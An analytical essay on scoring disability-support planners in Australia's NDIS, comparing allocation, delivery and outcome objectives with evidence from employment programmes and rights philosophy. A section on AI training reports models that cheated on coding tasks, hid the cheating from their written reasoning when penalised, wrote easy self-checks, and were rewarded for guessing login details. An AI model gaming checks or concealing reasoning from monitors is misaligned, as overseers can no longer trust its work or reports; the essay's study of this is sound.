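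Complaints take days or weeks. The NDIA counts complaints about its own decisions and service, while the NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission, the scheme's regulator, handles complaints about providers. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, participants made 12,162 complaints to the NDIA in the June 2025 quarter, 14,109 in the September quarter and 13,390 in the December quarter. The last figure is about 18 for every 1,000 participants, and plans were the most common subject. People complain more readily about a bad provider than about the lack of one, and those who have little energy or speak little English may not complain at all. The NDIA now closes 96% of complaints within 21 days, but it can close a complaint about a missing therapist without finding the participant a therapist.

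The effects reach hospitals after weeks or months. A patient who is medically ready to leave may have to stay because they lack an accessible home, equipment or care workers. State governments run the public hospitals, and the NDIA publishes how long its participants wait, on average, to leave once they are medically ready. The average fell from 27 days in March 2023 to 14 in the June 2026 quarter and 13 in the September 2026 quarter.

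That is a large improvement, and it counts against any claim that displaced need has been growing everywhere. But the waits are uneven. More than half of participants now leave on the day they are medically ready, so if the 13-day average covers everyone, the rest wait more than 26 days on average.

The delay also starts only when doctors say a person can go home, so it leaves out someone whose carer stopped coming, who then fell, spent a week in hospital and went home on time. The agency could reduce the delay by moving hospital patients to the front of the queue. This would help them and free beds, but somebody at home would wait longer for the same worker.

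These delays also move costs from one government budget to another. Suppose a hospital bed costs $2,000 a day and support at home would cost $500. A 26-day delay then costs the hospital $52,000 and saves the disability scheme $13,000. In the scheme's own accounts, the failure appears as slower growth in spending. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *NDIS reforms. Rejected clients form queues elsewhere* that changes to the NDIS are already shifting patients and costs to other parts of the health system.

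An emergency can follow a missed visit within hours or, as with an infected pressure sore, months later. State health departments and ambulance services hold the records of these emergencies, but someone has to link them to NDIS data to show that the patient had an unused budget. Registered providers must report serious incidents to the regulator, but nobody has that duty for a person with no provider. The best causal evidence that a lack of home care can send people to institutions is still the Arkansas experiment, where people offered an allowance to hire their own carers used nursing homes less.

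Provider exits are usually the slowest sign of trouble, because a business can lose money for years before it closes. Smith (2026), in *Disability providers' average annual losses climb to almost $500,000, peak body warns*, reports that average losses at "quality" providers rose 70% in a year to almost $500,000, which implies losses of roughly $290,000 the year before. The reported figures come from industry representatives, who have a reason to stress bad news.

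Insolvencies are harder to exaggerate. Dynamic Business' *Small allied health practices could become collateral damage in NDIS reforms* cites data from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, in which first-time insolvencies among allied health providers rose 300% in two years. Allied health includes speech pathologists, physiotherapists and occupational therapists. The rise may have started from a small number, though, and a failed company's therapists may join another clinic. Insolvency figures can also miss lost services, which matters more in a thin market. When a solvent company stops its monthly visits to a remote town, the town can lose its only therapist without an insolvency being recorded.

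### The 2026 cuts

The reductions that began on 1 October 2026 show how these measures change when budgets fall. The government kept its proposed percentages of 50% for community participation and 10% for daily living skills.

Its main reason was cost. The scheme grew by 10.5% in 2025–26, and governments want annual growth of 5% to 6% or lower. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also argues that these budgets are out of line with other programmes. Participants in supported independent living (SIL) had an average of $84,030 a year for community participation, while the highest level of Support at Home gives an older person $78,106 for everything. An average daily living skills budget of $13,460 buys about 69 hours of therapy, whereas Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, subsidises five allied health sessions a year for people with a chronic disease plan. The department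 accepts that community participation is central to the scheme, but thinks help with washing, eating and moving about should come first.

The cuts do not touch that kind of personal care. Within the two affected categories, the government also exempts:

- employment supports
- disability-related health supports and high-intensity supports
- intensive and complex behaviour supports
- customised and wearable technology
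- hearing services.

People who receive funded 24-hour support can ask for extra money if their budgets for daily life, home and living, and community participation total at least $215,030. The NDIA says the reduction itself is not a reviewable decision.

Bennett and colleagues at the Grattan Institute support most of the wider reforms but call these cuts blunt. A person can qualify for the NDIS because a disability severely limits their social interaction, then lose half the money meant to address it. The cuts also take the most from people with the greatest needs. On Grattan's figures, people in SIL or specialist housing had an average of $79,000 for community participation and will lose about $40,000, while other participants had $15,000 and will lose $7,500. (The department puts the average for people outside SIL at $29,885, probably because it leaves out those with no such budget.)

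They reject the comparison with aged care because people with disability are nearly 20 percentage points more likely than older Australians to report barriers to taking part in social and community activities. They also expect family members, mostly women, to fill the gap. The government has promised a $200 million Inclusive Communities Fund to help community groups include people with disability, but Grattan had earlier estimated that general community-based disability support would cost more than $700 million a year. Bennett and colleagues calculate that the scheme would reach its long-term growth target without the cuts, which save $13.2 billion over four years.

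The department replies that people can go out less often or share a worker. If two people split an $80 hour, each pays about $40, so half the budget could buy the same number of hours. Sharing works for a bowling trip in Melbourne, but not for someone who needs a worker's full attention or has nobody nearby who wants to do the same thing. A person who now shares a worker looks the same in the payment data as one who goes out half as often.

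### Higher utilisation, no more support

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tells participants that a 50% cut will not necessarily halve their spending, since they may not be using the whole budget. This is true, but it also means utilisation rates will rise. Suppose three people each have $15,000 for community participation and keep spending as before until the money runs out.

| Person | Spending before the cut | Utilisation before | Spending after the cut | Utilisation after |
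|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,000 | 27% | $4,000 | 53% |
| Ben | $7,500 | 50% | $7,500 | 100% |
| Chi | $13,000 | 87% | $7,500 | 100% |
| All three | $24,500 | 54% | $19,000 | 84% |

Nobody receives more support, although Ben goes from 50% to 100%. The whole saving comes from Chi, who loses $5,500 of help. For someone who spends a share u of a budget b, a half cut reduces payments by

max(0, u − 0.5) × b

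Cutting each budget to past spending, which the department rejected, would have saved nothing at first because it would have removed only money that people were not using. To reduce payments straight away, the government had to take support from people who were receiving it.

But the department's objection to the rejected option also applies to Ben. If he spent only half his budget because his town had too few workers, either kind of cut leaves him with $7,500. When another provider opens, he will have no money left to hire it, just like the person in the fourth year of the averaging rule. The flat cut does treat Ana better, because she can still increase her spending by $3,500.

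### What anyone can know so far

The cuts began on 1 October 2026. The government expected one participant in six to have their budget reduced in the first four months, when the agency reassesses their plan, and the rest between February and September 2027. If the early reductions are spread evenly, about one participant in twelve had been affected by the start of December 2026. The latest quarterly figures end on 30 September, so the 13-day hospital delay predates the cuts and is a baseline for judging their effect.

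The early signs come from organisations that expect to lose income. The Queenslander's *Stress, panic as arts disability cuts start to be felt* (2026) reports that disability arts groups predict they will have to reduce staff. The cuts did not cause the providers' losses or the rise in insolvencies, which mostly or entirely predate October, but the losses and insolvencies do mean that some providers had little money in reserve when the cuts arrived.

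Some of the usual warning signs will also be weaker. Participants cannot ask for a review of the reduction, so review figures won't count their objections to it. Fewer people can request early reassessments. Support coordinators no longer can, although they had made about a quarter of the plan change requests in two samples the agency checked. A fall in requests would therefore not be evidence that people need less. From 1 December, participants and plan managers have 90 days to claim for a service instead of two years. Payment data will be complete sooner, but they will leave out any support that workers delivered and nobody claimed for in time.

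Several of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's own measures of success are ambiguous in the same way. The first is whether the changes help to meet the growth target, but unmet need also helps to meet it. Another possible measure is the number of registered providers, which could rise while the total number of providers falls, because registration becomes compulsory for more kinds of support from July 2027. The department also suggests looking for "reduced reliance on formal supports over time", which could happen because a person has learned to catch the bus or because their support worker has left town.

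The department acknowledges that some of its aims are hard to measure, and says it will improve the measures as it develops an evaluation. Bennett and colleagues want the law to require regular reviews of how the savings affect participants, with the findings tabled in parliament. These reviews would need measures from outside the agency. The delays below are approximate, and run from when support fails to when officials could see the failure in the data.

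| Measure | Who holds the data | What it detects | What it misses | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | NDIA | Money granted but not spent | The reason, and any shortage that a smaller budget now hides | Three to six months |
| Requests for early reassessment | NDIA | Changes in a person's abilities or circumstances | People whose only problem is a missing provider | Weeks to months |
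| Complaints | NDIA and the NDIS regulator | Problems that people are able and willing to report | People who have given up or do not know where to complain | One to four months |
| Delay in leaving hospital | State hospitals and NDIA | Patients who lack a home, equipment or workers to go to | People struggling at home, and admissions that end on time | Several months |
| Emergency visits and serious incidents | State health departments and the NDIS regulator | Sudden, serious harm | Isolation, slow decline, and whether the person had an unused budget | Days for one case, a year or more for linked records |
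| Provider losses and insolvencies | Industry bodies and ASIC | Businesses in financial trouble | Providers that stay open but stop serving a town | One to several years |
| Unpaid care and carers' work | ABS and NDIA | Care that has moved to relatives | People with no relatives to help them | Up to several years |
| Log of unsuccessful requests for support | Nobody at present | Who asked for what, and which providers refused | People who never ask | Days, if a scheme kept one |

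## Are outcome objectives better than allocation objectives?

An outcome objective scores a planner on how people's lives change after the planner has finished its calculation, using measures such as hospital delays, complaints and relatives' lost working hours. The attraction is that a planner could not as easily look successful while people went without support.

Suppose a planner grants four children 40 hours of speech therapy each:

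| Child | Hours granted | Hours delivered | Did the child's speech improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, whose town has no therapist | 40 | 0 | No |
| Eve, who has a poor therapist | 40 | 40 | No |
| Fin, who has a good therapist | 40 | 40 | Yes, because of the therapy |
| Gia, whose town has no therapist | 40 | 0 | Yes, from starting school |

Under an allocation objective, the scheme has four successes. Under a delivery objective, the successes are Eve and Fin, and under an outcome objective they are Fin and Gia. The scheme helped only Fin, so all three objectives count too many successes. Only the outcome objective excludes both Dan, who had no therapist, and Eve, whose therapist didn't help her, but it counts Gia's progress as the planner's success when it came from her first year at school.

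| | Allocation | Delivery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it registers | Whether the grant matches assessed need | Whether support arrives, and how much | Whether life improves, for any reason |
| Who can affect it | The planner | The planner, providers and the person | All of these, plus families, schools, employers and luck |
| How soon anyone knows | The same day | Days to months | Months to years |
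| How to game it | Adjust the assessment to fit the grant | Record short or useless visits, or serve whoever is cheapest to reach | Choose people who will do well anyway, or neglect what the survey leaves out |

Governments have paid for outcomes on a large scale, mostly in programmes that help people find work. These programmes are a favourable test of outcome objectives because a job is easier to define and verify than a better life.

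### Paying for jobs in Britain

The Work Programme started across Great Britain in 2011 and took new participants until 2017. The government paid contractors mainly when a long-term unemployed person had stayed in a job for three or six months, with further payments if the job lasted. It left contractors largely free to decide how to help. It offered more for people who were harder to place, to discourage contractors from concentrating on the easiest cases.

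The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) reviewed results up to March 2014. Among people aged 25 and over on the main unemployment benefit who had completed the programme, 27% had found lasting work, about the same as under earlier schemes. Among new claimants of the benefit for people with an illness or disability, the figure was 11%, compared with 12% under earlier schemes. The government had expected 22%, which it later accepted was too high. Contractors planned to spend 54% less on each harder-to-help participant than they had promised in their bids.

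The government assigned people to contractors at random, so a contractor could not choose its participants, but it could choose which of them to help. Suppose a contractor is paid £6,000 for a job outcome, and a course costs £1,000. The course raises one participant's chance of a job from 50% to 70%, and another's from 10% to 20%. It earns the contractor an extra £1,200 on average for the first person and £600 for the second, so the contractor buys the course only for the first. The payment would have to exceed £10,000 before the second course was worth buying. In the trade, favouring the first person is called "creaming" and neglecting the second is called "parking".

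Higher payments for some groups fix this only if everyone in a group is about equally hard to help. Carter and Whitworth studied how much people varied within the programme's nine payment groups, and report that evaluations still found creaming and parking to be common. Part of the cut in spending may also have been involuntary, because contractors who place fewer people earn less and then have less to spend on the next person, much as a budget tied to past spending shrinks after a shortage.

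The bonus scheme, which was meant to reward high performers, failed in a different way. Its measure of performance was very sensitive to changes in the number of people referred. For example, a measure that divides this year's jobs by this year's new participants rises when fewer people join, because last year's larger intake is still finding work. The National Audit Office found that all 40 contracts, including the worst, were likely to qualify for bonuses in 2014–15, costing £31 million in total. With an accurate measure, the bonuses would have cost £6 million.

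None of these figures measures how many people found work because of the programme. The first published estimate of its effect is in the Department for Work and Pensions' impact assessment, *The Work Programme* (2020), which appeared more than three years after the last person joined. It compared people who reached a year of unemployment just before the programme closed with people who reached it just after. Of the first group, 38% took part. Assuming the programme made no difference to the rest, participants spent on average about 46 more days in work over two years and 70 fewer on benefits. Seasonal and other changes over time might account for up to 16 of the 46 days. The department estimated the benefit to society at £1.75 for every £1 spent.

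This is fairly good evidence that the programme helped people, at least in its final months and in its largest group of participants, those aged 25 and over who had been claiming for a year. It is not evidence that payment by results was the reason, because the comparison was with having no such programme. The designer of a planner needs to know whether the same money would have done more under a different objective.

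The 2020 assessment also shows that the payments were only weakly tied to the programme's effect. The department set its minimum standard 10% above the number of job outcomes it expected without any programme. A contractor that just met the standard would therefore be paid for eleven jobs for every ten that the department expected people to find on their own. In *Evaluating Public-Private Partnerships in Employment Services*, Gamage and Martins used records on all two million participants to separate the contractors' contribution from the business cycle. A disability scheme that scored providers on employment would need to make the same separation with far fewer people.

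### Job training in the United States

American job training offers a more direct test of whether programmes that score well are doing good work. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, which ran from the 1980s to the end of the 1990s, the government judged local training centres on participants' employment and earnings when they left the programme and 13 weeks later. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) calls this system a widely emulated model for government agencies.

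Sixteen of the more than 600 centres also took part in an experiment. They randomly gave some accepted applicants access to training and denied it to others for 18 months, so researchers could measure the effect of training as well as the scores. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), Heckman and colleagues tested whether the two went together:

1. They divided participants into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and how recently the person had worked.
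2. For each subgroup, they calculated the average score on each official measure.
3. They calculated the subgroup's gain from training by comparing people who had been offered it with those who had not, over 18 and 30 months.
4. They checked whether subgroups with higher scores had larger gains.

Better results on these measures mostly did not go with larger gains. Among women, 15 of the 16 relationships between measures and gains were negative. Each extra dollar of hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with a $578 smaller gain in earnings over 18 months. Results for men were mixed, and slightly better for measures of employment than for measures of pay. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains for either sex.

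That last figure makes the scores look a little worse than they were. The estimated gains for small subgroups were very imprecise, so even a perfect measure could not have explained most of the variation in them. Most of the negative relationships were also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It is fair to conclude that a centre's score gave almost no indication of how much good it did.

An outcome objective can penalise useful training, because training can make people look worse at first. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) point out that someone whom a programme encourages to get more education may work and earn less in the short run but more later. Therapy can follow a similar pattern. A person learning to travel alone may go out less for a few months while they practise one bus route, and a planner scored every quarter on how often they go out would cut the lessons.

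Selecting easy cases was less wasteful than its critics feared. Heckman and colleagues estimated the gain from training at each point in the earnings distribution by assuming that training did not change people's ranking. For women, the gain was zero up to the 20th percentile, because people there earned nothing with or without training. Between the 20th and 90th percentiles, it was fairly steady at about $800. Choosing a woman at the 70th percentile over one at the 40th therefore made little difference to the programme's total earnings gain.

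It still matters who gets the help. A programme that was efficient at raising earnings would exclude people like those in that bottom fifth. But a disability scheme exists partly for them, and their lives may improve in ways that earnings do not measure.

Heckman and colleagues also review six other studies. Four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. The study most favourable to short-run measures looked at a programme that trained welfare recipients as home care aides. Everyone received the same training and the participants were fairly similar, so differences between people were less likely to explain differences in results. Participants in a disability scheme vary far more.

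The experiment could not show whether the standards made staff work harder, which might have been their main benefit. Barnow and Smith's (2004) survey of the evidence, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, found that such standards did not push programmes towards larger average effects, but did encourage cream-skimming and other strategic behaviour. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* adds that officials learn a measure's weaknesses over time, so designers should expect to keep revising the rules.

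### Why rewards draw effort away from what nobody measures

Economists had a general explanation for this behaviour before most of the evidence was gathered. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay someone who divides their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A care worker, for example, has to turn up for visits, which is easy to record, and do the job well, which is harder to record. A bonus for each visit makes careful work less worthwhile relative to making more visits.

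With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and k is how much effort on the unmeasured task falls for each unit added to the measured one. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c is how quickly extra effort on the measured task gets harder for the worker.

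Without noise, the denominator is 1. If an extra unit of effort on visits is worth $10 and visits are the only task, the best bonus is $10. If an extra unit of effort on quality is worth $8, and each extra unit of effort on visits takes half a unit from quality, the best bonus falls to $6. If quality is worth $20 a unit, the best bonus is zero. A flat wage then produces better care than any payment per visit, even though the visits are useful and the employer can count them perfectly.

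The result applies to outcomes as well as visits. An employment target would lead disability providers to put less effort into friendships, health and safety unless the scheme measured those too. More measures help up to a point, but some will be noisy, and the formula implies weak rewards for those.

An AI planner would not be risk-averse, so r = 0 in the formula and the noise term disappears. That alone does not justify much stronger rewards, because the numerator does not change. The planner still has a fixed amount of money and workers' time, so whatever it moves towards the measured goal is taken from other uses. It is also likely to find those trades faster than a care worker would.

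### What the NDIS outcome surveys can show

The NDIA asks participants about their lives when they join and again when it reassesses their plans. In September 2026 it reported that the share of participants aged 15 and over taking part in community and social activities had risen from 33% at entry to 41% at the latest reassessment. It gives this as evidence of improved outcomes.

The March 2026 tables from the NDIA give more detail. These figures are for people with at least six reassessments, about 48,000 participants:

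| Measure and age | At entry | First reassessment | Latest reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In community and social activities, 15 and over | 37% | 42% | 46% |
| In paid work, 15 to 24 | 6% | 10% | 28% |
| In paid work, 25 to 34 | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| In paid work, 55 to 64 | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| In paid work, 25 to 64 | 27% | 27% | 25% |

The rise in reported community participation is probably real, but the survey has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the scheme caused it. People may apply when their lives are going unusually badly, and some of them would have recovered anyway. Anyone who joined during the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 was likely to report little social activity at entry, whatever their disability. If participation among similar people outside the scheme had risen from 33% to 38%, the scheme's effect would be three percentage points rather than eight.

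The flat employment figures are just as hard to interpret. For people aged 25 to 64, they might mean that the scheme has no effect on employment, and for many participants that is quite possibly true. But employment fell among people nearing retirement, as it does in the general population, and some disabilities get worse with age, so the fall might have been larger without the scheme. Employment rose in the youngest group, but teenagers generally become more likely to have a job as they grow up, so some or all of that increase might have happened anyway.

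Setting a target for the level of an outcome adds another distortion, because an agency can score better by admitting people who already have busy social lives. The NDIA's target for community participation in 2025–26 was 43%. Among people whose latest survey was their second reassessment, participation rose from 30% to 35%, which missed the target. The group in the table passed it, but had started seven points higher.

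The surveys can still be useful. The agency could link each person's answers to their payments and see whether people who cannot find providers improve less. A comparison group would be better still, and the agency has two chances to create one. Adults will move to the new way of planning in stages, and if a lottery decided who moved first, the people still waiting would show what would have happened without the change. The 2026 cuts will also reach people on different dates. Comparing people whose plans renew in February 2027 with similar people who renew in September would give an early estimate of how the cuts affect people's lives, as long as the agency surveys both groups between those dates.

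### England's randomised pilot

*Evaluation of the Individual Budgets Pilot Programme* (Glendinning, Challis and colleagues, 2008) reports on a trial of personal budgets in 13 English local authorities. All but one of the authorities randomly assigned people either to an offer of an individual budget or to the usual arrangements. The researchers analysed interviews with 959 people, 510 in the budget group and 449 in the comparison group, about six months after they agreed to take part.

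By then, only 371 of the 510 people in the budget group had completed an assessment, 280 had a support plan, and 231 (45%) had support in place. Only 117 had definitely been using it for more than three months. An allocation objective would have counted most of the group as successes, while a delivery objective would have counted fewer than half.

The two groups as a whole did not differ significantly in overall quality of life, psychological wellbeing or unmet social care needs. In the budget group, 48% of people felt in control of their daily lives, compared with 41% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the 45% who had support in place, it would be about 15 points among them. That assumption is generous, because planning itself may have made people feel more in control, but the calculation shows how slow delivery can hide an effect.

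The results varied by user group:

| User group | Main difference on these measures | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| People with mental health problems | Better quality of life with the offer of a budget | Only 129 people, and not significant without proxy answers |
| Older people | 45% with the offer showed signs of psychological ill health, against 29% without | The gap shrinks to 36% against 31% without proxy answers |
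| People with learning disabilities | 46% with the offer felt in control of daily life, against 35% without | Just short of statistical significance |
| Younger people with physical disabilities | None that was significant | |

Proxy answers matter because someone other than the participant answered every question in 24% of the interviews. Chance is also a concern because two of the 20 tests in the main comparison of wellbeing by user group were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

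The interviews support the result for older people more convincingly than the numbers do. Some had accepted a budget because a social worker suggested it, and then had paperwork they did not want. Others feared overspending, or being left without care if they fell out with a worker they employed. Of the older people who already had a care package, 39% had not changed it and did not plan to, so they took on the work of managing a budget for the same care.

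The pilot may also understate the effect of budgets. Of the participants who already had care packages, 26% were receiving direct payments, a similar arrangement, compared with 4% nationally, so some of the comparison group already controlled their own money. Cash and Counseling, the American experiment with allowances, found larger benefits, but it began with many people getting no paid care.

A planner trained on the pilot's outcomes alone would probably conclude that individual budgets do little for most people and harm older ones. The delivery figures suggest a different explanation for many of them, which is that their support had not started. The outcome data are still needed to explain why older people whose support had started were no happier for it.

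### Supervising the steps or the answer

AI researchers have a similar argument about how to train language models. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each sound step towards that answer.

Early results favoured training on the steps of a solution over training on its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models to choose the best of many attempted solutions to a maths problem. The model trained on people's ratings of individual steps picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. Gia's case illustrates a weakness of outcome supervision, which rewards a model even when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

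Outcome supervision later worked extremely well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model in 2025 with simple automatic rewards, mainly for correct final answers. The model's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the judge.

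Other work from 2025 found problems with both. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often described the cheating in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning about cheating, the model learned to leave it out and went on cheating. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a compromise in which an overseer judges each step by how useful it is likely to be later, and the model gets no reward for what actually follows. In one test, a model wrote its own checks and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy checks, and MONA largely prevented this.

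Two 2026 results described earlier also show that both kinds of supervision can fail. Training environments that used outcome supervision rewarded Anthropic's model for guessing login details. Process supervision failed when a model reviewed another copy's planning steps, because the reviewer had no more information about the simulated world than the copy it was checking.

That last result applies almost unchanged to support planning. An official who checks that each step of a budget calculation followed the rules will approve 40 hours of therapy in a town with no therapist. Process checks work only if the official knows something relevant, such as which clinics are taking clients. The compromise in *MONA* is roughly equivalent to having a local coordinator judge, before a plan begins, whether the person is likely to be able to use it.

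The success of outcome supervision in mathematics carries over much less well to care planning. A computer can check a mathematical answer in seconds, and outside events don't change whether the answer is right, whereas Dan's outcomes could improve because he has started school, whatever his plan. A model can also attempt the same problem thousands of times, so luck averages out, but nobody can repeat a year of Dan's childhood with a different plan.

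### Hours of poor service

Delivered support looks like a sensible compromise between allocation and outcome objectives. Officials can measure it within days if providers confirm visits, and it shows a shortage directly. A planner can also increase it by commissioning a visiting team or correcting its list of providers, whereas it has much less influence over outcomes such as whether someone makes friends.

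But Eve's 40 useless hours count as much as Fin's 40 good ones. NDIS prices already have this problem to some extent. *Market stewardship*, a paper from the Australian disability organisation Purple Orange, argues that payment is mostly by the hour, with no clear link to what the hour achieves, and that most providers charge the maximum and offer much the same thing. It gives the example of a provider that is very good at getting people into lasting jobs but costs 50% more per hour than the price cap. Participants whose budgets are subject to the caps can't buy that service.

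Even if the cap were lifted, a planner with a delivery objective would not choose the better service. $4,000 buys 50 hours of ordinary support at $80 an hour, or about 33 hours of the better service at $120, and a planner that counts hours will choose the 50. If research found that an hour of the better service does twice as much good, the planner could count each of those hours double. The better service would then count as about 67 hours, and the planner would choose it.

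The weights in that calculation can come only from evidence on outcomes. This suggests a way to use outcome data without paying anyone for results. Researchers can work out which services help which people, and the scheme can use their findings to decide how much an hour of each service should count.

Purple Orange favours introducing outcome payments carefully, because they show providers clearly what the scheme is meant to achieve. It recognises that the payments could deter providers from taking people with complex needs, so it suggests judging a provider on all its clients together and allowing for how complex their circumstances are. One way to do this is to subtract the result expected for each person from the result they achieved, then average the differences.

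That would reduce the incentive to select easy cases, but it creates a problem for small providers. Suppose 40% of a provider's clients can be expected to take part in community activities in a given year. With 20 clients, the actual share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60% by chance alone. This variation could average out for a large city provider, but a therapist who visits three remote towns would gain or lose income more or less at random and might stop going, which makes outcome payments riskiest in thin markets.

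### Combining the three

A scheme does not have to choose one objective for every purpose. The strengths and weaknesses of the three suggest using each at a different speed:

1. When the planner sets a budget, auditors check a sample of assessments against independent ones. This is the allocation test, and it protects people from a planner that makes its other scores look good by understating their needs.
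2. From week to week, the scheme scores the planner on delivered support, using confirmed visits and a log of failed searches. It gives extra weight to people who are getting the least, so that the planner can't raise its score just by serving whoever is cheapest to reach.
3. Every year or two, researchers measure outcomes in randomly chosen groups that receive different services, or the same service at different times. The scheme then updates the weights on each kind of support, and drops services that do not help.

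In the weekly score, the planner maximises

Σ wᵢvₖxᵢₖ

where xᵢₖ is the hours of service k that person i receives, wᵢ is the extra weight for people who are getting little, and vₖ is the value of an hour of that service according to the outcome studies. The planner gets no direct reward when an individual finds a job or makes a friend, so it has no reason to favour people who were about to do so.

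The third step needs a large sample. If about 40% of people take part in community activities, an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference requires roughly 4,200 people in each of two groups. The NDIS as a whole easily has enough participants for this, but a single town does not. National outcome studies and local delivery records therefore complement each other, although a service that works in Sydney may work differently in Arnhem Land.

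This design can fail in several ways. If researchers underrate friendship because it is hard to measure, the weights will be too low and the planner will neglect it, as Holmström and Milgrom's result predicts. Weights based on averages will also be wrong for some people, such as the older participants in England who wanted their care left alone, so participants should be able to turn down a highly rated service without the planner losing points for it. The studies also take time, so a new service needs a provisional weight, and its provider will want that weight to be high.

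How much weight to give each objective depends on the support. An allocation objective is good enough when the grant is itself what the person needs, as with a regular payment into a bank account, or when several local providers have room and the person can easily tell a good one from a bad one. In both cases, people are likely to receive what they are granted. An allocation objective is also the right test of whether the planner treats people with the same needs equally.

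A delivery objective suits support whose benefit is obvious and whose failures are easy to notice, such as helping a person out of bed. The worst failures in this kind of help are missed visits, which outcome data would reveal too late.

Scoring a planner on outcomes makes most sense when many similar people receive a similar service, results come quickly, and there is a comparison group. Refugee placement comes close to meeting these conditions, as the Swiss trial showed. Housing for people with disability might meet some of them, because moving into a suitable home can change a person's life within months, and a lottery for vacancies would be fair and would provide a comparison group. Speech therapy for children in remote towns meets almost none of them, so the planner there should first be scored on whether a therapist came.

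## Should an entitlement be cut to what can be supplied?

A planner scored on whether a therapist came could improve its score by no longer granting therapy in towns without one. In the earlier example of a remote district, 20 people each need 10 hours of help a week and providers can offer only 100 hours in total, so the planner would cut each person's entitlement to 5 hours. There are respectable reasons for doing this, although it looks like gaming the score.

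### The case for a smaller promise

People make plans around what officials tell them. A woman granted 10 hours of help may move out of her parents' home, or her father may take a job, and either decision can go badly wrong if only 5 hours are supplied. If officials had granted 5 hours, the family would have been disappointed but would have known how much help to expect.

A smaller grant also shares out the available hours. If all 20 people can pay for 10 hours, the first ten to book could take all 100, and they will probably be the ones with an energetic relative or a good support coordinator. A limit of 5 hours each leaves some for everybody. Sharing the hours is a better reason for a smaller grant than honesty, because an official could correct a misleading promise by telling the woman the truth.

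At $100 an hour, the district's residents leave $520,000 a year unspent. Ten such districts would leave $5.2 million a year, which could pay for help elsewhere.

But a scheme can release most of that money without cutting anyone's grant, just as an insurer doesn't hold enough cash for every customer to claim at once. Suppose each district has a 10% chance each year of finding enough workers to use its full budget. A reserve of $1.56 million, enough for three districts, would be sufficient in about 99% of years and free the other $3.64 million. This assumes that districts recover independently. A national pay rise for care workers might let them all recover at once, and the scheme would then need more money quickly.

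### What a person has when nobody can supply the hours

If the entitlement is the only figure on file, cutting it removes the evidence that anyone needs more. The same thing happens gradually when budgets are set from past spending. Cutting the entitlement also removes the funded demand that might attract a new provider. A separate statistic of need would preserve the evidence, but it would not give the woman anything to claim. An entitlement might, depending on what kind of right a person can have to hours of care that no one can supply.

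The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, imagines Nowheresville, where people are kind and dutiful but nobody has rights. Its residents are grateful when others treat them well. When others leave them without things they need, it does not occur to them to complain, because they have no concept of being owed anything. Feinberg thinks that being able to make claims is a large part of self-respect. On this view, cutting the woman's entitlement to 5 hours takes something from her even if she was never going to get the other 5, because she can now only ask for them as a favour.

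Feinberg defines a right as a valid claim, one that the governing rules or moral principles recognise. It is a claim *to* something and *against* someone. Scarcity makes it harder to identify whom the claim is against, because there may be nobody who plausibly has a duty to provide the missing goods.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that people proclaim universal rights to goods and services without showing who is obliged to provide them. Such rights must be established through institutions, she writes, and "if they are not there is no right" (quoted from her earlier work in Sen, 2004, *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*). The abstract of O'Neill (2004), *Global justice*, adds that the obligations must be feasible for those who have to carry them out.

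Under O'Neill's test, an NDIS participant has a right to money, because the agency must pay it, but not to therapy, because nobody must provide it. This does not mean the agency should cut the grant. When nobody has a duty to honour a right, the remedy can be either to withdraw the right or to give somebody the duty, and O'Neill wants to look beyond governments for others who could act. In the remote district, that might be a regional health service or a provider with a visiting team.

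Feinberg is more forgiving and allows a "manifesto sense" of the word "right", in which a person in need has a claim "against the world, even if against no one in particular". Nobody is yet at fault for failing to meet it. But he calls such claims the seed from which rights grow, and thinks governments should treat them as potential rights that guide policy now.

The economist Amartya Sen goes further, and answers two objections separately. He answers O'Neill's objection by arguing that a right can create loose duties as well as exact ones. His example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. In the account he relies on, neighbours watched and did nothing, though later reporting found that account exaggerated. Sen argues that the murderer broke an exact duty, and the neighbours broke a looser duty to consider seriously what help they could reasonably give.

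The other objection is that nobody can have a right to what is impossible. Sen takes it from Maurice Cranston, who asked how poor countries could reasonably be expected to provide social security and paid holidays for millions of people. Sen replies that no government can fully guarantee freedom from assault either, and few people conclude that there is no such right. He also thinks it is a mistake to invoke "ought implies can" here. Providers in the remote district have no duty to deliver 200 hours this week, because they have only 100. But the agency may well have a duty this week to help make 200 hours possible next year, because 200 hours are needed.

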